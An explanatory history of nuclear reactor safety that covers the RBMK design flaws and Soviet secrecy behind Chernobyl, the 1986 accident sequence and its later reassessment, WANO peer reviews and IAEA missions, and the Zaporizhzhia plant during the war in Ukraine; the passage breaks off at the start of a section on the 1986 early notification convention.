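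Outside the United States, accidents provide most of the evidence, because no other country had published its precursor scores when Wheatley and colleagues wrote their paper. They count five commercial reactors with serious core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. They leave out experimental and military reactors, and a few cases in which less than 1% of the core melted.

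The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The usual international guideline for existing plants is a core damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 per year. At that limit, about two damaged cores would be expected in that time. If Fukushima counts as one accident, there have been three, which is not surprising because the probability of three or more at that rate is about a third. At the *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of one in 20,000, the probability of three or more would be about 8%.

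Counting each Fukushima reactor separately gives five damaged cores, well above the guideline's two. But the three reactors there did not fail independently. Most assessments consider one reactor at a time, although a single flood can disable several on the same site and leave the staff to deal with all of them at once.

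## The Soviet RBMK reactors: what was known before Chernobyl and who was told

Of the five commercial power reactors that have suffered serious core damage, four lost their cooling, and only Unit 4 at Chernobyl was damaged because its power ran out of control. Unit 4 was an RBMK, a type that the Soviet Union built in series from the early 1970s. By the end of 1983, Soviet engineers had measured both faults that later destroyed Unit 4 and had proposed most of the repairs.

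Much of the evidence comes from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which wrote it. It includes two Soviet reports from 1991, one by a commission that N. A. Shteynberg chaired for the Soviet regulator and the other by a working group, led by Armen Abagyan, that included the heads of the institutes responsible for the reactor. The reports differ over how much to blame the operators but agree about the reactor's faults.

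### Steam that raised the power

An RBMK's core is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. About 1,660 vertical tubes run through it, each holding fuel and boiling water, and the steam drives two turbines. Because the moderator is graphite rather than the cooling water, an RBMK can have a positive void coefficient, which means that more steam raises the power.

Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from a steady state. At zero the power is constant, and above zero it grows. How dangerous that growth is depends on a small share of the neutrons, about half a percent in an RBMK, which physicists call β. Most neutrons appear at the moment a nucleus splits, but these come from the fragments, typically seconds later. While reactivity is below β, the power cannot grow without the late neutrons, so control rods can usually keep up. Above β it can grow without them,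 and the power can multiply many times within a second.

The design documents gave the RBMK a negative void coefficient, but measurements at the first one, at Leningrad, showed that the coefficient became positive as the fuel burned up and the staff removed absorbers. With 211 extra absorbers in the new core, it was slightly negative. With 32 left, turning all the water to steam would have added about 5β of reactivity. By simple proportion, and ignoring the counteracting effect of hotter fuel, raising the share of steam by 20 percentage points would have added 1β.

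The designers had assumed that the reactor would shut down if it lost all its water, but calculations from 1980 onwards showed the opposite. The designers had accepted a high void coefficient because it let plants get more energy out of each tonne of fuel. From 1976 the Soviet Union used richer fuel and a new automatic control system to make the reactors more stable, but the void coefficient at Unit 4 was still close to 5β.

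Low power made this worse. Anatoly Dyatlov, deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl and the senior officer present on the night of the accident, explained why in *How it was* (1991), an article he wrote after four years in prison. A small rise in power at a low level produces many times more extra steam, by volume, than the same rise at full power. The plant's staff had measured the overall effect of power on reactivity only near full power, where it was negative. Shteynberg's commission found no calculations or measurements for anything below half power, and no rule against running the reactor there.

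### Control rods that worked backwards at first

Unit 4 had 211 control rods. Most had a 5-metre absorber with 4.5 metres of graphite hanging below it. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the operators pulled the absorber up, which made the rod more effective over its full travel. But the graphite was shorter than the core, so when the absorber was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle and left 1.25 metres of water at the bottom.

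When a fully withdrawn control rod moved down, its graphite section pushed water out of the lower core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so reactivity rose there before the absorber arrived. The rod moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite took about three seconds to displace the water, and full insertion took 18 seconds, compared with two to four for American rods. The fault, known as the positive scram effect, mattered only if most of the rods were fully out.

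The operators had a rule that bore on this problem, although they did not know of the connection. It set limits on the operating reactivity margin, which is the number of control rods' worth of absorption left in the core. The rules called for a margin of 26 to 30 rods at full power. The chief engineer had to approve anything lower, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down. Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown cut reactivity strongly at a margin of 30 rods. At 15 it removed less than one β in the first six seconds, and at seven it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

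The operators thought the operating reactivity margin was meant to help them keep power even across a core so large that its parts behaved almost like separate reactors. Nobody had told them that withdrawing rods also increased the void coefficient and could make the shutdown system raise power instead of reducing it. They also had no gauge for the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it, taking 10 to 15 minutes to go through all its measurements.

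The designers' 1965 draft had a better shutdown system, with absorbers 7 metres long that covered the whole core and 68 rods reserved for emergencies. Later versions shortened the absorbers to 6 metres and then 5, and cut the emergency rods to between 20 and 24. According to a design document, a sudden shutdown was unacceptable where a plant supplied a large part of its grid's electricity, so the system was to lower the power gradually in all but one kind of emergency. INSAG-7 reprints the commission's judgement that the designers had analysed the shutdown system for its effect on electricity supply and not for nuclear safety.

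### Leningrad, 30 November 1975

*The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the first serious RBMK accident, mostly from memoirs. Its main witness is Vitaly Abakumov, an engineer on duty in the control room that night. The crew had reduced the reactor to half power to take one of its two turbines out for repair. An engineer then disconnected the wrong generator, the one still carrying load, and the protection system shut the reactor down.

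After a shutdown, the fuel accumulates xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons so strongly that it can keep a reactor from returning to full power for a day or two. The deputy shift supervisor ordered an immediate restart. To overcome the xenon, the operators had to pull out nearly all the manual control rods, which took the margin below the permitted limit. The senior reactor engineer, Mikhail Karrask, restarted the chain reaction on his second attempt, but only in one part of the core. He then adjusted the signals from the detectors so that the protection system would not react to the uneven power.

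The fuel in this small region overheated and a channel tube burst. A moisture alarm went off, and Karrask shut the reactor down. Staff later removed nearly a hundred leaking fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the people living nearby.

Abakumov put much of the blame on Karrask and the supervisor. He thought a less skilled engineer could not have restarted the reactor. Karrask believed the crew had saved the country from a catastrophe. Both men described a plant where output came first. Abakumov wrote that the crew broke the rules to keep their bonuses, and that the chief engineer had passed down a policy that applied at every Soviet nuclear plant. A two-hour stoppage could lose the plant over a million kilowatt-hours. These recollections come from people with reputations to defend, but investigators from the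 design institute independently described the trick with the detectors.

The Leningrad plant belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the nuclear weapons programme and was also responsible for the RBMK's design. The Ministry of Energy was about to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl. The weapons ministry investigated the accident alone, excluded the Ministry of Energy's representatives and did not let them read its files. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, was at Leningrad at the time and went to the control room the next day. He could not read the shift log because the plant's director had forbidden staff to share such information with people from the other ministry.

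The official cause of the accident was a manufacturing defect in the channel tube, but Shteynberg's commission concluded that the ministry's own experts had understood the accident as a result of the reactor's design. In May 1976 the ministry set up a commission on the RBMK's safety, which recommended more analysis of the effect of steam replacing water. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy, which supervised the reactor's physics, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system to counteract this effect, but RBMKs did not get one until after Chernobyl.

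Some of the lessons reached other RBMK plants, but without the reasons for them. According to Yusov and colleagues, the inquiry led to more control rods, better automatic control and the minimum margin of 15 rods. Dyatlov confirms that the margin rule came out of the Leningrad accident, and says staff at Chernobyl and other RBMK plants thought its purpose was to keep the power even. A crew that believes this may reasonably think it can go below the limit for a few minutes if the power looks steady.

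On 1 December 1975, the day after the accident, the Soviet government approved the technical design of Units 3 and 4 at Chernobyl.

### Chernobyl Unit 1, 1982

An accident in 1982 damaged fuel in Chernobyl's first reactor. INSAG listed it with the Leningrad accident as an event that had already revealed major weaknesses in the RBMK. Abagyan's working group described two accidents at unnamed plants that almost totally destroyed a fuel channel and the fuel inside it. Uneven power caused one, which fits Leningrad. The other, probably the one at Chernobyl, followed an interruption in the flow of water after someone had broken procedures.

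The group noted that the neighbouring channels had survived in both accidents. But each accident had destroyed only one channel, so they gave no evidence of what would happen if several burst at once. The space around the core could safely vent the steam from two burst channels. If more burst together, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate, tear open the remaining channels and jam the control rods or even pull them out.

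The two accidents led at most to limited changes, and INSAG found that the operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident. When Chernobyl had its own accident, seven years after a trainee from the plant had asked to see the log, its staff still could not compare the two.

### The measurements of 1983

In November and December 1983, physicists ran startup tests on two new RBMKs, Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4. They found that inserting control rods from the top of the core at first increased reactivity.

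This time people wrote letters about the danger. In one, on 23 December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown could add reactivity after a routine drop to half power, for example when a turbine went out of service. It expected closer analysis to reveal other dangerous situations. The proposals that winter were to redesign the rods so that no water remained below the graphite, to study how the reactor would behave in abnormal conditions, and meanwhile to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely.

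On 2 February 1984 the chief designer's institute informed other organisations and all the RBMK plants that it intended to set such a limit. Operators would be allowed to withdraw at most 150 rods completely and would have to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. The limit never appeared in the operating procedures, and the institute did not change the rods. INSAG thought the matter had apparently been forgotten. Many people believed that the conditions in which the effect would be important would never arise.

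The promised limit would not have been enough anyway. Shteynberg's commission calculated that a crew could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods. In February 1977 the chief designer had proposed a better fix, in which an emergency signal would also drive the reactor's short control rods into the core from below, where the extra reactivity would appear. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, never received this change.

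### Why the warnings led nowhere

The Soviet Union deliberately hid the causes of the Leningrad accident. Secrecy was normal in a ministry that made nuclear weapons, but this one was also protecting its reactor programme. The government planned to build 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, and the available pressurised water reactors were too small to do it alone. Leningrad was supposed to prove that the large RBMK was ready for series production. Finding its design at fault would have put the whole programme in doubt, whereas a faulty tube could have come from one bad batch.

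The designers themselves told the plants about the 1983 measurements, so secrecy does not explain what happened afterward. Almost everything then depended on the designers. They had designed the rods, they judged how serious the effect was, and they had to write the limit and monitor whether anyone applied it. A plant could not make an important change without the agreement of the chief designer and the scientific manager, who would not be legally responsible for the consequences. Nobody had a deadline, as was also the case with the question left unanswered at Babcock & Wilcox after the 1977 event at Davis-Besse.

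Until 1984, the Soviet nuclear safety regulator belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for the RBMK. Soviet rules required designers to list and explain every departure from the safety standards. The RBMK's designers listed none, and the regulators approved the plant. Shteynberg's commission later found that the design broke at least nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations, including the one that required the emergency button to stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably. In December 1984 an official council approved proposals to bring older RBMKs partly up to standard, but the proposals left out some of the characteristics that mattered in the Chernobyl accident 16 months later.

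Production targets probably mattered as well. Keeping more absorbers in the core requires richer fuel, and replacing rods means shutting reactors down. The commission wrote that the system of rewards and penalties encouraged operating staff to choose output over safety.

A clear letter to the plants might have prevented the accident even without replacing any control rods, if the explanation had reached the operators on shift. Operators who knew that the emergency button could increase the power would have had a strong reason to keep the reactivity margin up. Engineers had measured the effect on Chernobyl's own Unit 4, and the 1984 letter went to every RBMK plant, so some people at Chernobyl had presumably heard of it, but the operating procedures did not mention it.

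### The night of 26 April 1986

Engineers ran the test that night to find out whether, during a power cut, a turbine still spinning after losing its steam could run the pumps until the emergency diesel generators took over. The plant's safety design relied on this, but Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without the test, and earlier attempts at Chernobyl had failed.

The operators began to lower the power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m. the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, and the reactor stayed at about half power until after 11 p.m. At 28 minutes past midnight, during a switch between control systems, the power dropped from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30 or less. Xenon was building up, so the crew withdrew more control rods to raise the power again. They reached only 200 megawatts, though the test plan called for at least 700. They also started two more pumps, as the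 plan required, so that all eight were running. The water entering the core was now very close to boiling, and a little extra heat would turn a lot of it to steam. Calculations after the accident estimated that the equivalent of six to eight control rods remained in the core.

The test began at 1:23:04, when the crew cut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed down as expected, and the automatic controls kept the power steady. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why. Dyatlov, who was standing about ten metres away, remembered that the room was quiet and nobody seemed alarmed, and wrote that the crew had agreed beforehand to shut the reactor down during the test.

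Three seconds later, the instruments signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. The graphite had probably pushed the water out of the bottom of the core and caused a power surge there. The surge broke up fuel and turned more water to steam, which added reactivity. Within seconds, enough channels had burst to lift the cover plate and jam the rods about halfway down. Dyatlov heard two explosions one or two seconds apart.

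Nobody has fully reproduced the last ten seconds. In the three computer models that Abagyan's group used, the power rose by factors of 3.5, about 9 and about 80, and none of them produced the alarms that the instruments registered after three seconds. Some investigators therefore suspected that something else contributed, such as trouble with the pumps. INSAG thought that the positive scram was probably decisive but that the exact trigger did not matter much, because the reactor had several weaknesses that could have caused the same accident.

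### What the Soviet experts left out in Vienna

Some Soviet experts blamed the control rods almost immediately. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, who led a Kurchatov Institute group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, A. P. Aleksandrov, that the cause was the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics, not the operators' actions. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. By the end of the month, experts from the Ministry of Energy, including Abagyan, had also blamed the rods and the steam effect, along with the crew's violation of the margin.

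In June a scientific council chaired by Aleksandrov met twice to consider the causes. He had been the scientific leader of the Leningrad project, and his institute had supervised the RBMK's physics. According to Shteynberg's commission, the council blamed the accident solely on staff errors and gave too little weight to calculations that pointed to the design.

The Soviet Union had been slow to tell other countries about the accident, but in August its experts gave the IAEA a long, detailed account at a meeting in Vienna. They blamed "an extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. They described the void coefficient but did not mention that the control rods could raise the power. Dyatlov names Abagyan as a member of the delegation.

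INSAG published its first report, INSAG-1, in September. It had no independent evidence, found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for another. In its account, the operators therefore seemed to have recklessly broken one rule after another to carry out a test. INSAG did warn that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail.

Some analysts outside the Soviet Union found signs of the omission when they tried to reproduce the accident from the data presented in Vienna and had difficulty getting a power surge as fast as the one the Soviet experts had described. They looked for an additional source of reactivity, and Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the shutdown rods had supplied it. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at another IAEA conference in Vienna in 1987.

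The repairs also contradicted the official explanation. Less than six weeks after the accident, Soviet officials announced measures including extra absorbers, a minimum margin of 30 rods and a new upper stop that kept the rods 1.2 metres inside the core. Later they replaced the rods with ones that left no water at the bottom, cut full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate system that inserts 24 rods in under 2.5 seconds. Engineers had proposed several of these changes years earlier.

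### INSAG's correction and Dyatlov's objections

In 1992 INSAG went back over the accusations against the operators.

| Accusation in 1986 | INSAG's conclusion in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They disabled the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and did. It had no effect on the accident, but leaving the system off for 11 hours showed a poor attitude to safety |
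| They blocked the signal that shuts the reactor down when both turbines stop | The procedures required this at low power, and the signal might only have caused the explosion sooner |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam separators | A backup setting remained active throughout |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No document prohibited this, although the flow through some pumps was above the limit |
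| They let the margin fall below 15 rods | They did, but the consequences were far worse than anyone had told them |

Most of these corrections match what Dyatlov had written a year earlier. He mainly objected that the reactor had become a bomb and nobody in the control room could tell. No alarm sounded before the operators pressed the button, and the computer could not measure the margin while conditions were changing. He wrote that the reactor would have exploded even if the crew had abandoned the test and shut it down. He admitted that they had overlooked the low margin, but called the design "the sole reason" for the disaster.

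He had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Shteynberg's commission strongly supported much of it. The procedures allowed the reactor to drop automatically from full power to between 200 and 300 megawatts after a fault elsewhere in the plant. Within about an hour, even if the operators had made no mistakes, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut down might then have repeated the accident.

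Calling the design the sole cause goes too far. The crew changed the plan on the spot and started the test at less than a third of the planned power. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though nobody had done the calculations to check. The rules also required operators to shut down the reactor when the reactivity margin fell to 15 rods, whatever the reason. Dyatlov could reply that the staff had no way of reading the margin, but that was a reason to stop, because the margin had a legal limit. INSAG withdrew several of its accusations against the operators and shifted the emphasis to the design, but still considered the unapproved changes to the test the most reprehensible of their actions.

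Shteynberg's commission preferred to ask why the operators had been in that position. It quoted Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the injection pumps at Three Mile Island, as writing that operators should never have to face conditions that engineers had not already studied. No engineer had analysed an RBMK running at 200 megawatts with nearly all its control rods withdrawn.

### The origin of "safety culture"

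INSAG coined the term "safety culture" in its first report on Chernobyl to describe the safety regime that should prevail at a nuclear plant. It expanded the idea in a 1991 report, which traced safety culture to national law and how a country assigns responsibility. The IAEA's 1992 report applied the term to everyone involved with the RBMK, including designers, manufacturers, ministries and regulators, and concluded that the whole Soviet nuclear industry had lacked it.

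The wider meaning of "safety culture" fits the evidence much better. The term first appeared in a report that relied on a misleading account of the operators' conduct, and if it applied only to them, it would mean they should have respected a danger that others had hidden from them. Even the wider meaning describes the failure more than it explains it. Hiding the Leningrad accident and forgetting the Ignalina measurements are both consistent with a poor safety culture, but they needed different remedies. Chernobyl's staff needed access to another ministry's files in 1975, and in 1984 they needed someone outside the design institute with the power to demand new control rods.

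## The World Association of Nuclear Operators and international peer review

On 15 May 1989, three years after the explosion at Chernobyl, delegates from nearly every organisation that ran a nuclear plant met in Moscow and signed the charter of WANO. According to the encyclopedia article *World Association of Nuclear Operators*, the hosts were Lord Marshall, chairman of Britain's largest utility, the Central Electricity Generating Board, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that Marshall told the delegates the utilities should have done this earlier and that it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us".

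The members wanted to prevent accidents and improve the industry's public image. These aims were hard to pursue together because operators had to tell each other embarrassing things to prevent accidents, and most would do that only in private.

### Why operators and not governments

WANO is a worldwide version of INPO. Chernobyl convinced operators elsewhere, as Three Mile Island had convinced the Americans, that an accident at one plant could ruin the others.

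Governments already had an international body, the IAEA, but it had no right to inspect plants for safety. Its Director General, Hans Blix, explained why in *The International Framework For Nuclear Power*, a 1995 speech to WANO's members. The agency's founders had let it inspect for weapons work because a state might secretly want a bomb. They gave it no similar power over safety because they assumed that every state and operator would want to avoid accidents. They were right, but that motive wasn't enough. The Soviet ministry that hid the causes of the Leningrad accident did not want another one, but it also wanted to build more RBMKs.

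Blix was happy to leave WANO any job it could conveniently do. The operators were also quicker. Experts from IAEA member states began drafting a convention on nuclear safety in 1992, and it came into force in 1996. By then WANO had been reviewing plants for four years.

Operators were not clearly separate from governments, since Lukonin was a minister and the British state owned Marshall's utility. In practice, though, the arrangement let people who ran plants talk to their counterparts without regulators present. It also did not require any state to accept foreign inspectors, which probably made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept.

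### Exchange visits, regional centres and event reports

One of WANO's first aims was to send operating staff from every Soviet plant to the West and Western staff to every Soviet plant. According to the World Nuclear Association, it did this within two years, by 1991, and many plants went on to form lasting partnerships. By contrast, in 1975 staff at Leningrad could not even show their shift log to a trainee from Chernobyl.

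WANO has an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo. Each member belongs to a centre, which organises its reviews and handles its reports. The regions are only loosely geographical. The Paris centre's members include Brazil's Eletronuclear and China General Nuclear, while other Chinese companies sit on the boards of the Moscow and Tokyo centres. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, each centre has three seats on the Governing Board, one of which always goes to the head of the centre's largest member. The chairperson, president and chief executive make up the rest of the board.

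In 2019 WANO's members voted to add an office in Shanghai, as World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* (2019) reported. The office has 68 staff, according to WANO's *Shanghai Office*, and is in the second of three planned stages. Members would have to vote again for it to become a fifth full centre.

Plants send reports of failures and mistakes to their regional centre, which checks that they are clear and complete and passes them on to all members. In the late 1990s, WANO received only about 150 reports a year from more than 430 reactors, so most reactors sent nothing in a typical year. American utilities sent the NRC 165 event reports in 2024, from about 95 reactors. The two systems have different reporting thresholds, but a gap that large suggests many of WANO's members were not reporting events that others could have learned from.

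### Inside a peer review

In a peer review, staff from other plants inspect a plant. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, joined his first WANO team in 2013 and described the process the next year in Nuclear Engineering International.

The plant invites the peer review team, though WANO members must now host reviews. The team has up to 25 reviewers, who must have at least five years' experience in the industry, and a leader, who must have reached about the level of plant manager. WANO tries to include someone from each of its regional centres. About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its procedures, test schedules, organisation charts and analyses of past events.

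The team then spends at least ten working days on site. Reviewers usually work in pairs, each covering an area such as maintenance or chemistry with help from a member of the plant's staff. They watch people work, including control room crews in the simulator, and interview them, often through interpreters. They compare notes daily. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, explain that the team challenges every observation with the question "so what". A reviewer who has noticed an unlabelled valve, for example, has to explain how it could lead to harm.

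The team groups its observations into "areas for improvement", each with the facts behind it, the possible consequences and the likely causes. It also checks whether the plant has acted on the recommendations in WANO's most important event reports. Before leaving, the team goes through the facts with the plant's managers so that the managers cannot easily dispute them later. It also presents the main findings to the utility's chief executive. The report must not criticise individuals, and the team leader softens blunt wording.

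Only the utility and WANO's regional centres receive the report. Centre staff who were not on the review team check the findings and can arrange for experts from other plants to help with a difficult problem. A smaller team returns, about two years later by Kovynev's account, to see what has changed. If a plant does nothing, WANO can eventually confront the utility's board.

Until 2011 these reviews covered how people ran a plant, not its design or site, so a team visiting Chernobyl in 1985 would probably not have discovered on its own that the control rods could raise the power. But it would have looked at how the plant used operating experience, and it might have asked what the managers had done about the chief designer's letter of February 1984. It might also have noticed that the operators had a strict limit on the reactivity margin but no gauge for it.

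In 2003 WANO began reviewing new reactors before they first sustained a chain reaction, starting with units at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne in Ukraine. The second reactor at Three Mile Island was almost new when it melted. Chernobyl's Unit 4 had gone into service without the turbine test that its safety design relied on. Experienced operators could find that kind of omission before startup.

### From one plant in 1992 to all of them in 2009

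An international team carried out WANO's first peer review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary, according to WANO's own history. In 1998 WANO expected to have reviewed nearly 40% of its members' sites by the end of that year. It reached half of the world's plants in early 2000 and all of them by the end of 2009, four years later than Wahlström and colleagues had expected.

Seventeen years is a long time for a programme meant to find dangerous plants. Reviews were voluntary at first, so the plants most willing to hear criticism were probably reviewed early, while those with something to hide could delay.

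In 1997 WANO's chairman, Rémy Carle, began a review of the association itself. His successor, Zack Pate, the former INPO president who had written the letter about Peach Bottom, completed it. Two former WANO governors, Ray Hall and Bob Franklin, interviewed nearly 200 members, governors and staff. An article in Nuclear Engineering International summarised what they heard.

Members supported WANO's purpose and its regional structure, but some found it remote and too American. Pate attributed the complaint that it was too American to WANO's early reliance on INPO. Vince Madden, who directed the London office, admitted that most of the engineers who handled event reports were "overwhelmed by paperwork". Before 1979, reports from other plants had waited months on desks at Met Ed, and a worldwide system that sent every report to every member could easily cause the same delays.

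WANO responded by leaving exchange visits mostly to the plants and putting more effort into peer reviews and event reports. In August 1998 it published its first Significant Operating Experience Report. These reports analyse a serious event or trend and recommend what every member should do, much like the INPO reports that American utilities must act on. WANO also began sending small teams, usually for about a week, to plants that had asked for help with a particular problem, and it had made nearly 40 such visits by July.

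Hall and Franklin had both served on WANO's board, so their study was not independent. The interviews were still a sensible way to find out what members disliked, but they could not show whether plants had become safer.

### The IAEA's missions and the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The IAEA started its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) programme in 1982, before WANO existed, and had completed nearly 200 missions by late 2017. A mission usually lasts three weeks and covers much the same subjects as a WANO review. The main difference is that a government requests an OSART mission and regulators take part.

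The results of the IAEA's OSART reviews often become public. Wahlström and colleagues thought that this often made the reports "quite diplomatic", while WANO's teams could be more open. To reduce the burden on plants, the two organisations agreed in the 1990s not to schedule their reviews of the same plant within two years of each other.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which opened for signature in September 1994, commits each state with nuclear power plants to maintain a high level of safety in siting, design and operation. Each state reports on how it meets its obligations, and the other states review the reports at regular meetings. Blix thought WANO's success with peer review had helped persuade governments to adopt this method.

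| | WANO peer review | OSART mission | Convention review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The plant, as a duty of membership | The government, if it wishes | Every member state has to take part |
| Who reviews | Staff of other plants | International experts, including regulators' staff | Other governments |
| What they review | People at work on the site | People at work on the site | A country's report on itself |
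| Who sees the results | The utility and WANO's regional centres | Often the public | The public, for all national reports since 2017 |

The convention can address problems that a plant manager cannot fix, such as a regulator that belongs to the ministry it regulates, as the Soviet one did until 1984. But governments review each other using reports that each has written about itself. In 1986 foreign experts mostly believed the Soviet delegation's misleading account of Chernobyl. A review team at the plant is more likely to notice what a report leaves out.

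### What outsiders can know about the results

By 1998 WANO's performance indicators were improving worldwide. Madden said that WANO had contributed but did not deserve all the credit. The indicators do not justify a much stronger claim, because many countries had also tightened regulation after Chernobyl and most plants had more experienced staff.

A stronger test could, in principle, compare each plant's record before and after its first review, since plants had their first reviews at different times over 17 years. Blanco and colleagues made this kind of comparison for risk assessments at American plants. The test would have to account for the possibility that plants that volunteer for a review are already trying to improve. It would also need the date of each review and the plant's results, and WANO does not give outsiders information about individual reviews.

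Wahlström and colleagues, who had talked to WANO's staff, found some evidence that reviews did not always work, as the same findings kept recurring. The researchers suggested that findings might be too abstract to connect with everyday work, that some problems reflect dilemmas with no good solution, or that plants are too busy. WANO's staff recognised the problem but had no clear view of how to solve it.

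INPO had the same experience at Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant. WANO deals with dozens of governments, and no single regulator or insurer has powers that could give its findings the same weight. The World Nuclear Association therefore describes INPO's sanctions as tighter than WANO's.

Like INPO, Kovynev argued for confidentiality because staff speak more frankly in private, and the cautious wording of OSART reports supports this. But open reviews have sometimes produced results. After a team reviewed all of Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants in Canada in the 1990s, the utility shut several of them for long periods and put the full report on its website. In Sweden, high-level officials led two public reviews of utilities after an incident at the Barsebäck plant in 1992. Confidentiality therefore probably helps, but it is not essential to a frank review.

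It also disadvantages operators in countries new to nuclear power, who have the least experience of their own. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that a newcomer that has not yet joined WANO cannot see its database of review results, although the IAEA shares its own database on request.

Because reviews are confidential, each plant can also choose what to publicise. In July 2026 a team of 13 from the Moscow Centre spent two weeks at the *Akademik Lomonosov*, Russia's floating nuclear plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant* (2026), Rosatom, the state nuclear company, announced that the team had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022. The plant's director said that this put it on a par with Russia's best. The plant may have improved, but a more lenient team could also have reported fewer findings, and WANO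 does not comment on reviews. Wahlström and colleagues had warned in 2003 that using reviews to reassure the public could blur their purpose and start an unhealthy competition between plants.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and in early March its forces occupied Zaporizhzhia, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Ukraine's nuclear plants had belonged to WANO's Moscow Centre since 1989. On 31 March, WANO's board approved a request from Energoatom, the state company that ran the country's working plants, to move to the Paris Centre. A Ukrainian government notice, *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, lists 15 reactors that moved, including the six at Zaporizhzhia. The closed Chernobyl plant moved in July.

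Energoatom had begun moving to WANO's Paris centre before the invasion. The two centres reviewed the Rivne plant together in 2017, the first time WANO had done this. World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022* reported that in October 2019 Energoatom signed an agreement for Paris to conduct all its reviews from 2022. Its plants could still draw on people who knew their equipment, since WANO's *Paris Centre* page also lists the operators of Soviet-designed reactors in Hungary, Slovakia, the Czech Republic and Finland.

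In April 2022 the governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) suspended Russia from their Nuclear Energy Agency, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended*, but Russia remained a member of WANO. WANO still has its Moscow Centre, and Alexander Shutikov, who heads the Russian operator Rosenergoatom, sits on the Governing Board. In April 2026 the centre held a three-day meeting on repair documents at Russia's Novovoronezh plant. Plants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus took part, according to Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair*.

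Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, asked WANO's leaders to help stop what he called Russian nuclear terrorism. WANO could have expelled Russia's operators, but that would have hurt safety elsewhere, because Russia still runs RBMKs and the Soviet industry had shown what can happen when a country's reactors are closed to outsiders. But Ukrainian engineers now belong to an association where the head of Russia's main operator helps to set policy while Russia attacks their country. Tom Mitchell, WANO's chairman from 2019 to 2025, said in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that he was proud it had "remained united".

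In October 2022 WANO's board resolved that no member's plant should become isolated from the industry, but WANO did not get a review team into Zaporizhzhia. Its chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said that WANO would normally have scheduled a peer review at once, but could not do so until its people would be safe, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*. That month Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, decreed that the plant was under Russian control, which Ukraine called null and void. A peer review depends on a chief executive who accepts the findings and can act on them, but the company that had brought Zaporizhzhia into WANO's Paris Centre no longer controlled the plant.

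The IAEA has stationed experts at Ukraine's nuclear plants, including Zaporizhzhia, since 2022, and it has arranged eight local ceasefires so that crews could repair power lines. WANO supported the agency's call for a protection zone around Zaporizhzhia. As an association of operators, WANO has little to offer the two armies, while the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, could negotiate with the Ukrainian and Russian governments.

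By November 2026, all six Zaporizhzhia reactors had been shut down for more than four years. Russia's regulator had licensed three of them and was considering a fourth, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026). The operators said a licence did not guarantee a restart, which would also require safe conditions.

On 25 November the plant lost its last outside power line, reportedly because of military activity. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) counted this as the 28th time in the war that the plant had depended on diesel generators. The staff ran two generators, turned off the heating and stopped the pumps that cool the reactors, planning to restart the pumps from time to time. So long after shutdown, the fuel gives off little heat, so the staff had far more time to act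 than they would have had just after a scram. The water was still slowly warming, however. The IAEA estimated that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days.

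## The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident

Peer reviews like WANO's are meant to find a plant's weaknesses before an accident. The Soviet Union told other governments nothing about Chernobyl for almost three days, so governments also had to settle what a country must tell its neighbours once an accident has begun.

### How other countries found out

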